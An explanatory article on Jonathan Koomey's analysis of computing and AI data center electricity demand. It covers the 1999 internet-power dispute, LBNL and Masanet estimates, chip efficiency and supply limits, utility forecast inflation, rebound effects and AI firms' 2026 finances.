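# Jonathan Koomey on AI efficiency, hardware limits and forecasts of electricity demand

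## What earlier forecasts of computer electricity use got wrong, 1999 to 2023

Jonathan Koomey is an American energy analyst who has measured the electricity use of computers since the 1990s. Until 2003 he was a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory in California. He later moved to Stanford University and now runs his own research firm, Koomey Analytics. Much of his work is on data centers, the buildings full of servers that host websites, store files, and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. He argues that forecasters have long overstated how much electricity computers will use, and he applies that lesson to the current AI boom.

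His argument rests on one equation. Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a talk to Ohio manufacturers, gave it in this form:

electricity use (kWh per year) = service demand (computations per year) ÷ computing efficiency (computations per kWh)

Electricity use equals service demand, the amount of computing that users ask for, divided by efficiency. If both grow sixfold, electricity use stays the same. The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself, so a forecaster has to estimate how fast both will grow. Someone who projects demand but neglects efficiency gains will always overestimate electricity use. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a report that the chipmaker Nvidia paid for, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) call both growth rates deeply uncertain, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them.

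### The dispute over the internet, 1999 to 2002

On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by its columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills. They put the internet's electricity use at 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8% of the US total. Including all other computers raised the share to 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy "within the next decade". Koomey's recent slides give the period as 10 to 20 years. Amory Lovins, an energy-efficiency advocate, challenged the numbers in emails collected in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, which opens with the article's full text. The article was based on a longer report published by the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association, and Mills was the society's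 science advisor.

The US Environmental Protection Agency asked LBNL to check that report. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) kept Mills's list of equipment and replaced his assumptions with measurements where they had data. Five categories made up over four-fifths of Mills's total.

| Equipment | Mills (TWh/year) | LBNL (TWh/year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
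| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | About 19 kW each with cooling, instead of 250 kW |
| Servers for other web sites | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted web sites as if each were a server |
| Telephone central offices | 43 | 4.8 | Most draw 30 to 50 kW, instead of 500 kW |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | At most 200 watts for a typical PC, instead of 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | The same, with fewer hours online |

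The estimate for web servers shows how such errors multiply. Mills assumed that 4 million websites ran on 4 million servers, each drawing 1.5 kW. LBNL assumed five sites per server and 0.3 kW per server, which together cut the figure by a factor of 25. Across all categories, the memo lowered Mills's estimate of the internet's share of US electricity use about eightfold, from 8% to roughly 1%.

Mills defended his figure for PCs by arguing that many people leave a computer on for 50 hours a week, which at 200 to 300 watts uses about as much electricity a year as 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week. His arithmetic is right, since both come to roughly 600 kWh a year. But, as Koomey and colleagues replied, he had set out to count internet use, which surveys put at two to twelve hours a week. They also conceded that any line between internet computing and other computing is arbitrary, and recommended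 counting all the equipment instead.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the power needed to manufacture it. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, compared this with the 13% that Mills had just repeated to Congress. Mills told Congress that his figure was a ballpark estimate, comparable to guessing the size of a stadium crowd from the number of hot dogs sold. Such an estimate can work only if its inputs are roughly right, and his were wrong by factors of four to 25, all in the same direction. The consultancy Arthur D. Little also reached about 3% for commercial buildings in January 2002, according to *Information Technology and Resource Use*, an LBNL web page that records the dispute.

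Huber and Mills's projection that computers would use half of US electricity within ten years started from their mistaken estimate of 13%. They assumed that total US electricity use would grow about 3% a year, so computers' consumption would have to grow about 18% a year to reach half. At that rate, computers starting from a 3% share would reach only about 12% after a decade. To reach half, their consumption would have to grow about 36% a year. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the claim of one half implausible even over twenty years, and in all of its scenarios office and communications equipment used no more than 5% of US electricity by 2020.

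The growth trend was also doubtful. Huber and Mills wrote that web traffic was doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year, while Koomey puts the true rate at a doubling every year. Traffic also doesn't translate directly into electricity use, as two of their own examples show. Cisco's newest router at the time carried 16 times the traffic of its predecessor on the same power. The industry roadmap they cited projected that chips would gain 67 times the transistors and 4.5 times the clock speed over about a decade, for about twice the wattage. Huber and Mills gave these figures while arguing that demand would outrun any gain in efficiency.

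### Fast growth, then almost none, 2000 to 2018

Data centers did begin to use much more electricity, though Mills had the scale wrong. Their consumption roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide. It rose another 56% worldwide from 2005 to 2010, according to Koomey's figures in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). Annual growth thus slowed from about 15% to about 9%. Koomey told the energy news outlet Latitude Media that the industry noticed the doubling and responded with more efficient technology. The recession of 2008 and 2009 also slowed growth.

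The careful counts also had problems. In 2001 LBNL estimated that US data centers used no more than 0.12% of national electricity at the end of 2000. Koomey's later account of the period starts from about half a percent, roughly four times as much. The two figures may cover different facilities, which may explain part of the gap, but its size shows that even specialists can struggle to establish a starting point.

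Growth in data centers' electricity use then nearly stopped. Eric Masanet, Koomey and three co-authors published the main study in *Science* in 2020. They used a bottom-up model, which counts equipment and multiplies by the electricity each unit uses. According to Koomey's summary of the results, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), data centers worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over the same period, the number of "compute instances" (virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, which Koomey often rounds to sixfold.

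Energy use grew by a factor of 1.06 and output by a factor of 6, so by the identity, energy per unit of computing in 2018 was 0.18 of its 2010 level (1.06 ÷ 6), a fall of about 82%. Using the unrounded 6.5 for output growth gives 84%. Both figures imply a decline of about 20% a year, which matches the rate in the paper. The gain per computation may have been larger still, because output is measured in virtual machines, and one from 2018 probably did more work than one from 2010.

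Efficiency improved partly because operators fitted about five times as many instances onto each server, while the number of servers in the world grew only 30%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses, also fell by 25%. Together, these changes imply a 6.7-fold improvement (5 × 1.33), slightly more than the roughly 6.1-fold improvement implied by the totals. The factor of five partly reflects better chips, since a faster server can host more work. It also reflects higher utilization, because many corporate servers had sat mostly idle and software that splits one machine into many let operators fill them. Work also moved from company server rooms to very large "hyperscale" facilities, whose owners could afford better cooling and power equipment and kept their machines busier.

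Forecasters who extrapolated missed all this. The Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* listed several widely cited papers that had projected electricity use from market indicators such as data traffic. Some of these papers suggested that the electricity used by data centers worldwide might have doubled since 2010.

Electricity use seems to have stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2018 because efficiency improved almost as fast as demand grew, at about 25% a year against 26%, so the trend might not continue. Had demand grown 40% a year with the same efficiency gains, electricity use would have risen about 2.4 times over the period. Masanet and his co-authors wrote only that known efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly constant for one further doubling of demand, provided that industry and governments kept pushing for efficiency. At the 2010 to 2018 growth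 rate, demand doubles in about three years.

### The efficiency trend and the one-volt limit

In 2011, Koomey documented a longer trend behind the data center figures, in the efficiency of the chips themselves. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour, for a computer running at full capacity, doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s to 2000, multiplying efficiency more than ten billion times over those five decades. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, as Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD wrote in Electronic Design in 2016. This reduced the improvement per decade from roughly 76-fold to about 14-fold. Koomey overlooked the slowdown at first. He explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that it was already present in his 2011 data, but he had not examined the years after 2000 closely until he went back to them.

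The cause was voltage. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (roughly, the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. For about thirty years engineers shrank transistors and lowered the voltage together, a practice called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If a new generation reduces every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by 1.4 squared, so each switch takes about 2.7 times less energy. Power per square millimeter of chip stays constant even though there are more transistors and they switch faster.

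Around 2000, manufacturers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors, because below about one volt silicon transistors leak current when they should be off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by only a factor of 1.4, and faster clocks now make chips hotter. From about 2005, manufacturers began putting several processor cores on one chip, which raises performance if programmers can divide the work among the cores.

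For a while, cutting the power computers draw while idle made up for the lost savings. Most computers run at full output only 1 or 2% of the time, so lower idle power saves a lot of electricity. On tests of servers from 2009 to 2016, efficiency at full output doubled every 2.9 years, while efficiency in typical use doubled every 1.7 years. Koomey and Naffziger warned that these gains would run out as idle power approached zero, and noted that they were smaller for operators like Google and Amazon, whose servers were already busy.

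### The break after 2017

US data centers used about 60 TWh of electricity a year from 2014 to 2016, and their use began to climb in 2017, according to ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) estimated that it reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, when it made up 4.4% of all US electricity use (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). Koomey was one of the report's ten authors. LBNL (2025) attributed the growth since 2017 largely to AI servers, which carry graphics processors and other chips built or adapted for AI work.

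Koomey and his co-authors give a share of about 2% for 2020, a figure from the Electric Power Research Institute. LBNL's share for 2023 is more than double that. But LBNL's own series grew about 18% a year on average from 2018 to 2023, and steady growth at that rate would put 2020 at roughly 106 TWh, or 2.6 to 2.7%. The rise may therefore have been a little less sudden than the usual comparison suggests, though it was still far outside the earlier pattern.

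Koomey's own colleagues had not expected it either. He co-authored LBNL's 2016 report on US data centers, and actual electricity use in 2018 exceeded every scenario in it because the team had not foreseen the growth of AI servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *DOE* reported. LBNL slides posted by the Environmental Law Institute compare this miss with an older one. The natural extrapolation from the early doubling wrongly predicted another doubling by 2011, and the one from the flat years to 2014 wrongly predicted that use would stay flat until 2020. Careful counting had corrected Mills's base figure, but it did not help the LBNL team foresee a new use of computers.

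National totals did little to reveal the change. In 2000 Jay Hakes, the head of the government's Energy Information Administration, pointed out that US electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995 than in the decade before, which weakened the claim that the internet was driving up demand. Koomey similarly observes that total US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023. But the 100 TWh that data centers added in those five years is only about half a percent of national use per year. Mild weather or better appliances could offset an increase that small, so the flat total is weak evidence against the LBNL estimate.

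It is harder to say how much of the 2010s' efficiency gains can be repeated. Shayle Kann, the investor who interviewed Koomey for Latitude Media, pointed out to him that a company can move a given task out of an inefficient server room only once. That seems right for AI in particular, since hyperscale facilities already do much of that work. But LBNL found in its 2024 report that the wider shift to large facilities was continuing, so some of the gain remains. PUE cannot fall below 1.0, at which every kilowatt-hour goes to the computing equipment, so a facility already at 1.2 can save at most 17% by improving it. Idle power cannot fall below zero, and server utilization cannot exceed 100%. Koomey expects the next large savings to come from chip design, software and the AI models themselves, which have no limits as close as these.

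## Why efficiency and chip supply could slow growth, 2025 to 2026

In a February 2025 report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington policy group, and a March interview with Shayle Kann on Latitude Media's podcast Catalyst, Koomey explained why he expected slower growth. He argued that computing can still become far more efficient, and that factories can make only a limited number of chips, generators and transformers each year. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, paid for the report. Koomey also disclosed funding for other work on data center electricity from LBNL, AMD, the chip-design software company Cadence, Amazon and Microsoft. The companies benefit if regulators worry less about AI's electricity use. But Koomey also questions in the report whether customers will pay enough for AI to justify current spending, which runs against Nvidia's interests. The funding is a good reason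 to check his claims against other sources.

### Routes to higher efficiency

Since engineers can no longer lower chip voltages much, Koomey looks for savings in four other places. Engineers can change a chip's architecture, as they did when they put several cores on one chip. Programmers can write software that wastes fewer steps. Researchers can find better algorithms. His example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the traveling salesman problem, where a cleverer method needs far less computing. Companies can also build special-purpose chips that do one task very well, and design the chip and its software together.

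To show the potential, Koomey cites a 2020 article in *Science* by Charles Leiserson and colleagues, who sped up one matrix multiplication about 60,000-fold. Their first version, a simple program in Python, a convenient but slow language, took about seven hours. They rewrote it in a faster language, divided the work among the processor's 18 cores, arranged the data to suit the processor's memory and used its instructions for handling many numbers at once. The final version took less than half a second.

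AI models consist largely of matrix multiplications, but AI companies already have most of this gain because Nvidia and Google supply software that multiplies matrices efficiently on their chips. Leiserson's team started from code that no AI company would use, so its result is not a forecast for AI. The factor also measures time, and a processor with every core busy draws more power, so the energy saving is smaller. Other parts of the system use energy too. If multiplication accounted for 90% of the total, eliminating that energy use would cut the total only tenfold.

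In January 2025, while the report was in press, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly performed about as well as leading American models, ran more efficiently and cost much less to develop. Koomey and his co-authors added a note calling it a sign of how far software and training methods could reduce electricity use. Kann told Latitude Media listeners that DeepSeek could do the same work with less than a tenth of the energy. Neither he nor Koomey cited a measurement of electricity, and a low training cost is little indication of how much electricity a model will need once millions of people use it. Shares in power producers fell briefly, but the largest AI companies soon announced more spending, reasoning that cheaper AI would attract more use.

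Google has published much better data. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. This was a 33-fold drop from May 2024, which implies about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the processors and memory supporting them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, and cooling and power losses together used another 0.02.

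Changes to the models brought a 23-fold reduction, and keeping the machines busier brought a further 1.4-fold reduction. Google's newer models activate only the parts they need for a given prompt. Its engineers also train small models to imitate large ones, and have a small model draft text for a large one to check. They also use lower precision, which is not on Koomey's list. This means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chip moves and multiplies less data.

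The 33-fold figure is the fall in Google's median energy per prompt. To find the median, Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and took the average for whichever model served the middle prompt. If Google moved most users from a large model to a small one, the median would drop steeply even if neither model had improved. It also gives no extra weight to very long prompts, which use a disproportionate share of the electricity. The figure leaves out training, and Google's total electricity use still grew from 2023 to 2024. The result shows that energy per prompt can fall far faster than the 20% a year by which data centers cut energy per unit of computing in the 2010s, but it lowers electricity use only if Google then runs fewer chips than it otherwise would.

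Koomey expects further savings because he thinks the industry has barely looked for them. In a boom, companies buy every AI server they can get and worry about efficiency later. Once they run short of power or equipment, efficiency becomes a way to keep growing, as he believes happened after 2005. He told Latitude Media about a similar case at LBNL, where the supercomputing staff proposed a 40-megawatt machine. The director, Steven Chu, refused because the laboratory didn't have the power, and the staff redesigned the machine to draw 16 or 18 megawatts.

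The story fits his argument, but an AI company that runs out of power at one site can often build at another. Google's 33-fold reduction came during the boom, so at least one large builder was not neglecting efficiency. Koomey would not predict when growth would slow. He said another doubling of US data centers' electricity use by 2030 wouldn't surprise him, but he expected their use to level out after that.

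### What an AI server actually draws

Forecasters can also err by assuming that servers draw the maximum power on their specification sheets. Latif, Newkirk, Koomey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024). They used a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York with eight Nvidia H100 chips and a rated maximum of 10.2 kW.

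| Task | Median power (kW) | Average chip utilization | Total energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | n/a | n/a |
| Training an image classifier, 512 images at a time | 4.68 | 36% | 123 |
| Training the same classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 | 77% | 30 |
| Training a language model | 7.92 | 93% | 62 |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 | 100% | 10.5 |

While training the language model, the server peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18% below its rating. Multiplying the rated power by the training time would have overestimated the energy used by about 30%. For the image classifier, processing more images at a time raised the power by a third but cut the training time to a fifth and the energy used to a quarter. Large AI companies probably can't repeat that saving, since they already take care to keep their chips busy. The team tested only one server, and only on training.

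A follow-up that Koomey also co-authored, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), measured eight servers training one large model together and found that their power dropped at regular intervals. Chips can wait for slower calculations elsewhere in the network, or for new data to load, so estimating average power from the peaks would overstate it.

These findings usefully correct estimates based on rated power, but LBNL already uses them. In LBNL's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, based on the Brookhaven measurements. Some industry experts told them that the share could be as high as 50% where operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly. A hardware architect at a chipmaker supported the 20% figure but could not confirm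 that it holds when customers manage the machines themselves. If the share were 30% and the servers were somewhat busier, AI servers would draw about 28% more power on average in 2030.

### How chip output limits growth

The Bipartisan Policy Center report treats industrial capacity as an influence on electricity use, alongside demand and efficiency. Early in the boom, companies bought AI servers as fast as manufacturers could make them, and Koomey said buyers had to wait a couple of years for backup generators. He also thinks growth gets harder as the industry gets larger. By his account, each tenfold increase in computing has typically improved AI accuracy by 10 to 30%. Such an increase was manageable when the industry was small, but it now requires building on an enormous scale.

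Chip output limits how much computing companies can add each year. It does not fix the eventual total, because new chips join those already running and manufacturers can expand. LBNL's model puts the relationship this way:

servers running this year = servers running last year + new shipments − retirements

LBNL's inputs give a sense of the scale. Smith and colleagues project that manufacturers will ship 4.4 million accelerated servers, meaning servers with AI chips, to the United States in 2030. A typical one, with four graphics processors or a set of custom chips, would draw a little over 2 kW on average through the year. Cooling and power losses at AI facilities would add 13.6%, a PUE of 1.136. With 8,760 hours in a year:

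4.4 million × 2 kW × 1.136 × 8,760 hours ≈ 88 TWh per year

A single year's shipments could therefore use half as much electricity as all US data centers used in 2023. The estimate is rough. Servers with eight graphics processors draw more than 4 kW, and the calculation leaves out separate storage and networking equipment. It also assumes the servers run for a full year, although many would arrive partway through 2030.

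Retirements offset part of the increase. LBNL assumes that AI servers last five years, so those shipped in 2025 would retire in 2030. If only 1.5 million were shipped, as in 2024, and they also drew 2 kW each, retiring them would save about 30 TWh and leave a net increase of about 58 TWh. If shipments then stayed at 4.4 million a year, retirements would match shipments after five years, and these servers' electricity use would level off at about 440 TWh. Electricity use could therefore grow fast for several more years even if chip output were limited.

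Chips were scarce when LBNL collected its data, which run to November 2025. Manufacturers couldn't get enough dies, the pieces of silicon that they cut from wafers and package into chips. Recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 were also as much as half below earlier ones. These lower forecasts are weak evidence of lower electricity use, so they give Koomey little support. Part of the reduction comes from a change in what analysts count as one unit. Newer chips also contain more and larger dies, and their power use rises with die size. Buyers are getting fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips, and forecasts of revenue from AI chips rose substantially during 2025.

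A real shortfall of AI chips would matter more, since in LBNL's model 15% fewer chips would cut data centers' total electricity use in 2030 by about 11%. Smith and colleagues also conclude that each new generation of chips does more computing per kilowatt-hour, but demand has grown fast enough to outweigh the savings.

### Comparing utility forecasts with chip supply

Utilities base their demand forecasts partly on developers' plans, so chip supply offers a separate check. London Economics International made one such check in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), funded by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental law group. The consultancy added up forecasts covering 77% of the US power sector, using the lowest case where a forecaster gave several. The total was 57 gigawatts (GW) of growth in data center demand from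 2025 to 2030 (one gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh). The consultancy estimated that new AI chips made worldwide over the same period could support only 63 GW. The United States would need 90% of those chips, but it accounts for slightly less than half of world chip demand.

The chip supply estimate is the weak point. London Economics International started with 3.85 million AI chips shipped in 2023 and applied growth rates from the wider semiconductor industry to get 7.9 million in 2030. But manufacturers can shift production toward AI chips, so AI chip output can grow faster than the industry. LBNL counts just over 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024 and projects 19 million in 2030, which is growth of about 18% a year. Its count includes custom chips such as Google's, which London Economics International left out.

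The two estimates differ less in power than in number of chips. London Economics allowed more than 1,750 watts per chip in 2030, including cooling and other equipment, so its 7.9 million chips would need about 14 GW. The 88 TWh calculated from LBNL's inputs equals an average of 10 GW, or about 530 watts for each of 19 million chips. LBNL's figure per chip is lower partly because the average includes long periods when servers are not busy. If 10 GW of new AI servers could reach the United States in 2030 alone, the utilities' forecast of 9.5 GW of growth a year is not clearly impossible. That growth would require a very large share of the world's chips, and shipments would have to rise early enough in the decade.

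In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for the consultancy Grid Strategies. By November 2025, utility forecasts implied about 90 GW of data center growth by 2030. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW from expected chip shipments, and a database of planned projects listed about 60 GW due to open before 2029. Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities were probably overestimating growth by about 25 GW. That seems plausible, but TD Cowen's projection dates from mid-2024 and doesn't reflect the later growth in spending on chips.

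Utilities' past forecasts give mixed support to the view that current forecasts are too high. Koomey's report found that utilities' forecasts usually exceeded actual electricity generation between 2009 and 2023. But in 2022 utilities expected national peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, and Wilson and colleagues put the actual growth at 25 GW. Both comparisons cover all uses of electricity, so they are only indirect evidence about data centers.

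### Duplicate requests for power

Koomey's report gives another reason that utility forecasts may be too high. Before choosing a site, a developer often asks several utilities about prices and grid connections. Each utility may then receive an interconnection request, an application for a connection of a stated size, for the same data center. Suppose a developer wants one 500-megawatt facility and applies to four utilities. If each utility assumes a 50% chance that the project will go ahead in its territory, their forecasts together include 1,000 megawatts for it, twice the facility's actual size.

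Utilities struggle to correct for this. Applying costs little, and developers usually don't sign binding contracts until later. Groups quoted by London Economics International say that PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, has no way to check whether a project in one utility's forecast also appears in another's. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centers under construction. Many utilities also earn a regulated return on the power plants and lines they build, so they have little reason to doubt a request.

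Data center developers asked AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, for much less power once applying became more expensive. The utility had stopped accepting new data centers in 2023, and by the summer of 2025, 50 customers were asking for 30 GW, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). In July 2025 the state regulator ordered special terms for data centers (PUCO, 2025). Large ones now have to sign 12-year contracts, pay minimum charges even if they use less power, and pay three years of those charges if they leave early. Developers also had to pay a fee and file a formal request for a grid study. They filed for only 13 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, and by February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW.

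This is good evidence that many requests were not firm plans, but we can't tell from it how many were duplicates. Some developers may have been speculating, and others may have taken serious projects to places with easier terms. Evans reported in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues AEP's figures were inflated from the beginning. The remaining demand is still very large. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the new terms took effect, which brings the total to nearly 18 GW. The recent peak demand from all its customers combined is 10.5 GW.

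Removing duplicates would lower forecasts that utilities build from these requests, but not LBNL's forecast, which starts from shipments of servers and chips.

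## Whether cheaper AI means more electricity use, 2025 to 2026

Better efficiency lowers electricity use only if people don't respond by using much more computing. After DeepSeek released its cheap model in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that they would. Kann told Latitude Media listeners that most of the industry had come to agree. In this view, unmet demand for AI is so large that any saving goes into using more AI, and energy use doesn't fall. Nadella and others called this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, a British economist who wrote in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

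Economists use the term "rebound effect" when greater efficiency leads people to use something more, which cancels part of the expected saving. If a new car needs half as much fuel per mile and its owner drives 10% more, fuel use falls by 45% instead of 50%, so the owner loses a tenth of the expected saving. In the Jevons paradox, the extra use more than cancels the saving, and total use rises.

Koomey answered that rebound is usually only about 10 to 20%. A more efficient car is a little cheaper to run, so people drive a little more. He put energy at 7 or 8% of costs in the economy as a whole. The share is larger in data centers, but servers and buildings still cost more than energy there. He thought Nadella's argument rested on an assumption that demand for AI is nearly unlimited, and he wanted people to examine that assumption directly.

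In their Bipartisan Policy Center report, Koomey and his co-authors distinguish energy efficiency from technological change in general. Computing gets cheaper for many reasons at once, and people buy more of it when its benefits clearly exceed its full cost, of which electricity is only one part. New technology also replaces older equipment that used energy. Growth that follows a better chip is therefore poor evidence that the chip's energy savings caused it.

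### How strongly users would have to respond

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose energy makes up 20% of the cost of an AI service. If computing becomes twice as energy-efficient and nothing else changes, energy costs halve and the price falls 10%, provided the company passes on the saving. What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, use rises just enough to keep total spending the same, which here means a rise of 11% (1 ÷ 0.9). Each computation needs half as much electricity, so the total falls 44% instead of 50%. In general:

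electricity use after ÷ before = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity ÷ efficiency gain

In this example, electricity use would rise only if a 10% price cut more than doubled AI use, which requires an elasticity above about 6.6.

Now suppose that a better algorithm halves the computing needed for each task. The company needs half as many chips as well as half the electricity. If all its costs fall by half, the price does too, and electricity use rises if elasticity is above 1.

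| Change | Price | Electricity use at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 | Electricity use rises if elasticity exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per computation halves | −10% | −47% | −44% | −38% | 6.6 |
| All costs per task halve, including energy | −50% | −29% | No change | +100% | 1 |

The 20% share is probably too high for a new AI data center. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modeled a facility with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and estimated its total cost at $8.5 billion a year. Under the group's assumptions about electricity prices, cooling and equipment use, electricity accounts for about $0.59 billion of that, or 7%. At that share, doubling energy efficiency alone would cut the price by only 3.5%, and the elasticity would have to be nearly 20 for electricity use to rise.

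Koomey is therefore right that saving energy alone would cause little rebound. In the 20% example, his range of 10 to 20% corresponds to elasticities of about 0.9 to 1.7, which are not extreme. But most of the savings he expects in AI come from chip design, software and better models, which also usually reduce the number of chips needed for a task, as DeepSeek's model did. A rebound figure taken from cars is a poor guide to such advances, because better mileage doesn't make the car itself cheaper.

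The Bipartisan Policy Center report also contains evidence for a strong response. Koomey and his co-authors write that AI researchers put all their efficiency gains back into better performance, so electricity use rose. A research team with a fixed budget behaves as if its elasticity were 1. When the cost of computing halves, the team buys twice as much, and its electricity use doesn't change if all costs fall together. AI companies' budgets also grew, which pushed electricity use up further.

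Rebound can also be large where power is scarce. A company with a 500-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve will use any energy it saves to run more chips. If its efficiency doubles, it does twice the work and still draws 500 megawatts. A saved kilowatt-hour is worth more to the company than the price of the electricity, because it allows sales that the company could not otherwise make.

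The distinction between energy efficiency and technological change helps in deciding which policies save energy. Better cooling, for example, should save electricity with little rebound unless power is the bottleneck. But a utility can't tell from this distinction whether total electricity use will rise, because that depends on how much AI people will buy as its full cost falls.

### Koomey's doubts about paying demand

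Koomey gave several reasons in 2025 to doubt that people would buy enough AI services. AI systems had told users to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, and companies are legally responsible for what their agents do, whether human or computer. He thought it an open question whether developers could ever reduce such errors enough, since the models work with probabilities and learn from data full of human mistakes. He also said OpenAI was losing so much money that it had no obvious way to become profitable without far more demand and higher prices.

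When companies sell AI below cost, current use is a poor guide to future use. If a company had to double its prices to break even and the price elasticity of demand were 1, its customers would use half as much. In his August 2026 talk to Ohio manufacturers, Koomey still listed prices far below the cost of delivery as a reason for caution, but added that this was changing.

Kann shared the concern about revenue. He cited an essay by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who had estimated that AI companies needed $600 billion in revenue to justify spending on data centers. Kann guessed the figure had since grown to perhaps $2 trillion and said actual revenue was nowhere near enough.

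But he objected that electricity use can keep growing without infinite demand, as long as demand exceeds what the industry can build given shortages of chips, transformers, labor and power. If customers want ten times as much AI as companies can supply, demand could turn out to be half as large as expected without slowing construction.

Koomey replied that this was effectively the same assumption, because it still supposes companies can sell everything they manage to build. When Kann said that demand would not be the limiting factor in the near term, Koomey added only that "near term" meant the next few years. They disagreed less about those years than about the longer forecasts. Koomey thinks that planned projects offer some guidance for two or three years, but that anyone who claims to know how much electricity data centers will use in 2035 is making it up.

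### What AI companies' finances show in 2026

Demand for AI has grown a lot since that conversation. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*).

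Anthropic also reported its first profit. OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue in the quarter when Anthropic overtook it in sales, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI still covers the cost of ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people who don't subscribe. It also cut prices on two of its newest models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese models.

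Billing data also suggest that customers care about price. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, looked at data from 70,000 companies that use cards issued by Ramp. In July 2026, 8% of these companies' spending on Anthropic models went to the expensive Fable 5 and 28% went to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) took this as evidence that Fable's cost had held back its use. The figures cover a single month and show only how customers chose among Anthropic's models, so we can't use them to estimate how much total use would grow if all AI became cheaper.

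Customers' sensitivity to price makes it harder for OpenAI to raise prices to cover its costs, as Koomey suspected. It also means that customers will use more AI when it gets cheaper, which Nadella's argument requires.

It is also unclear whether the spending will pay off. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, not far below its revenue in the previous quarter. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money, so construction depends more on the confidence of lenders and investors than it did in 2025. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

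Epoch AI's cost model allows a rough estimate of how much revenue the forecast growth in electricity use would require. Its 1-gigawatt facility would use about 7.1 TWh a year, at a total cost of $1.2 billion per TWh. In LBNL's central forecast, AI servers and their cooling use about 405 TWh in 2030, which would cost around $490 billion at the same rate. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of about $86 billion a year.

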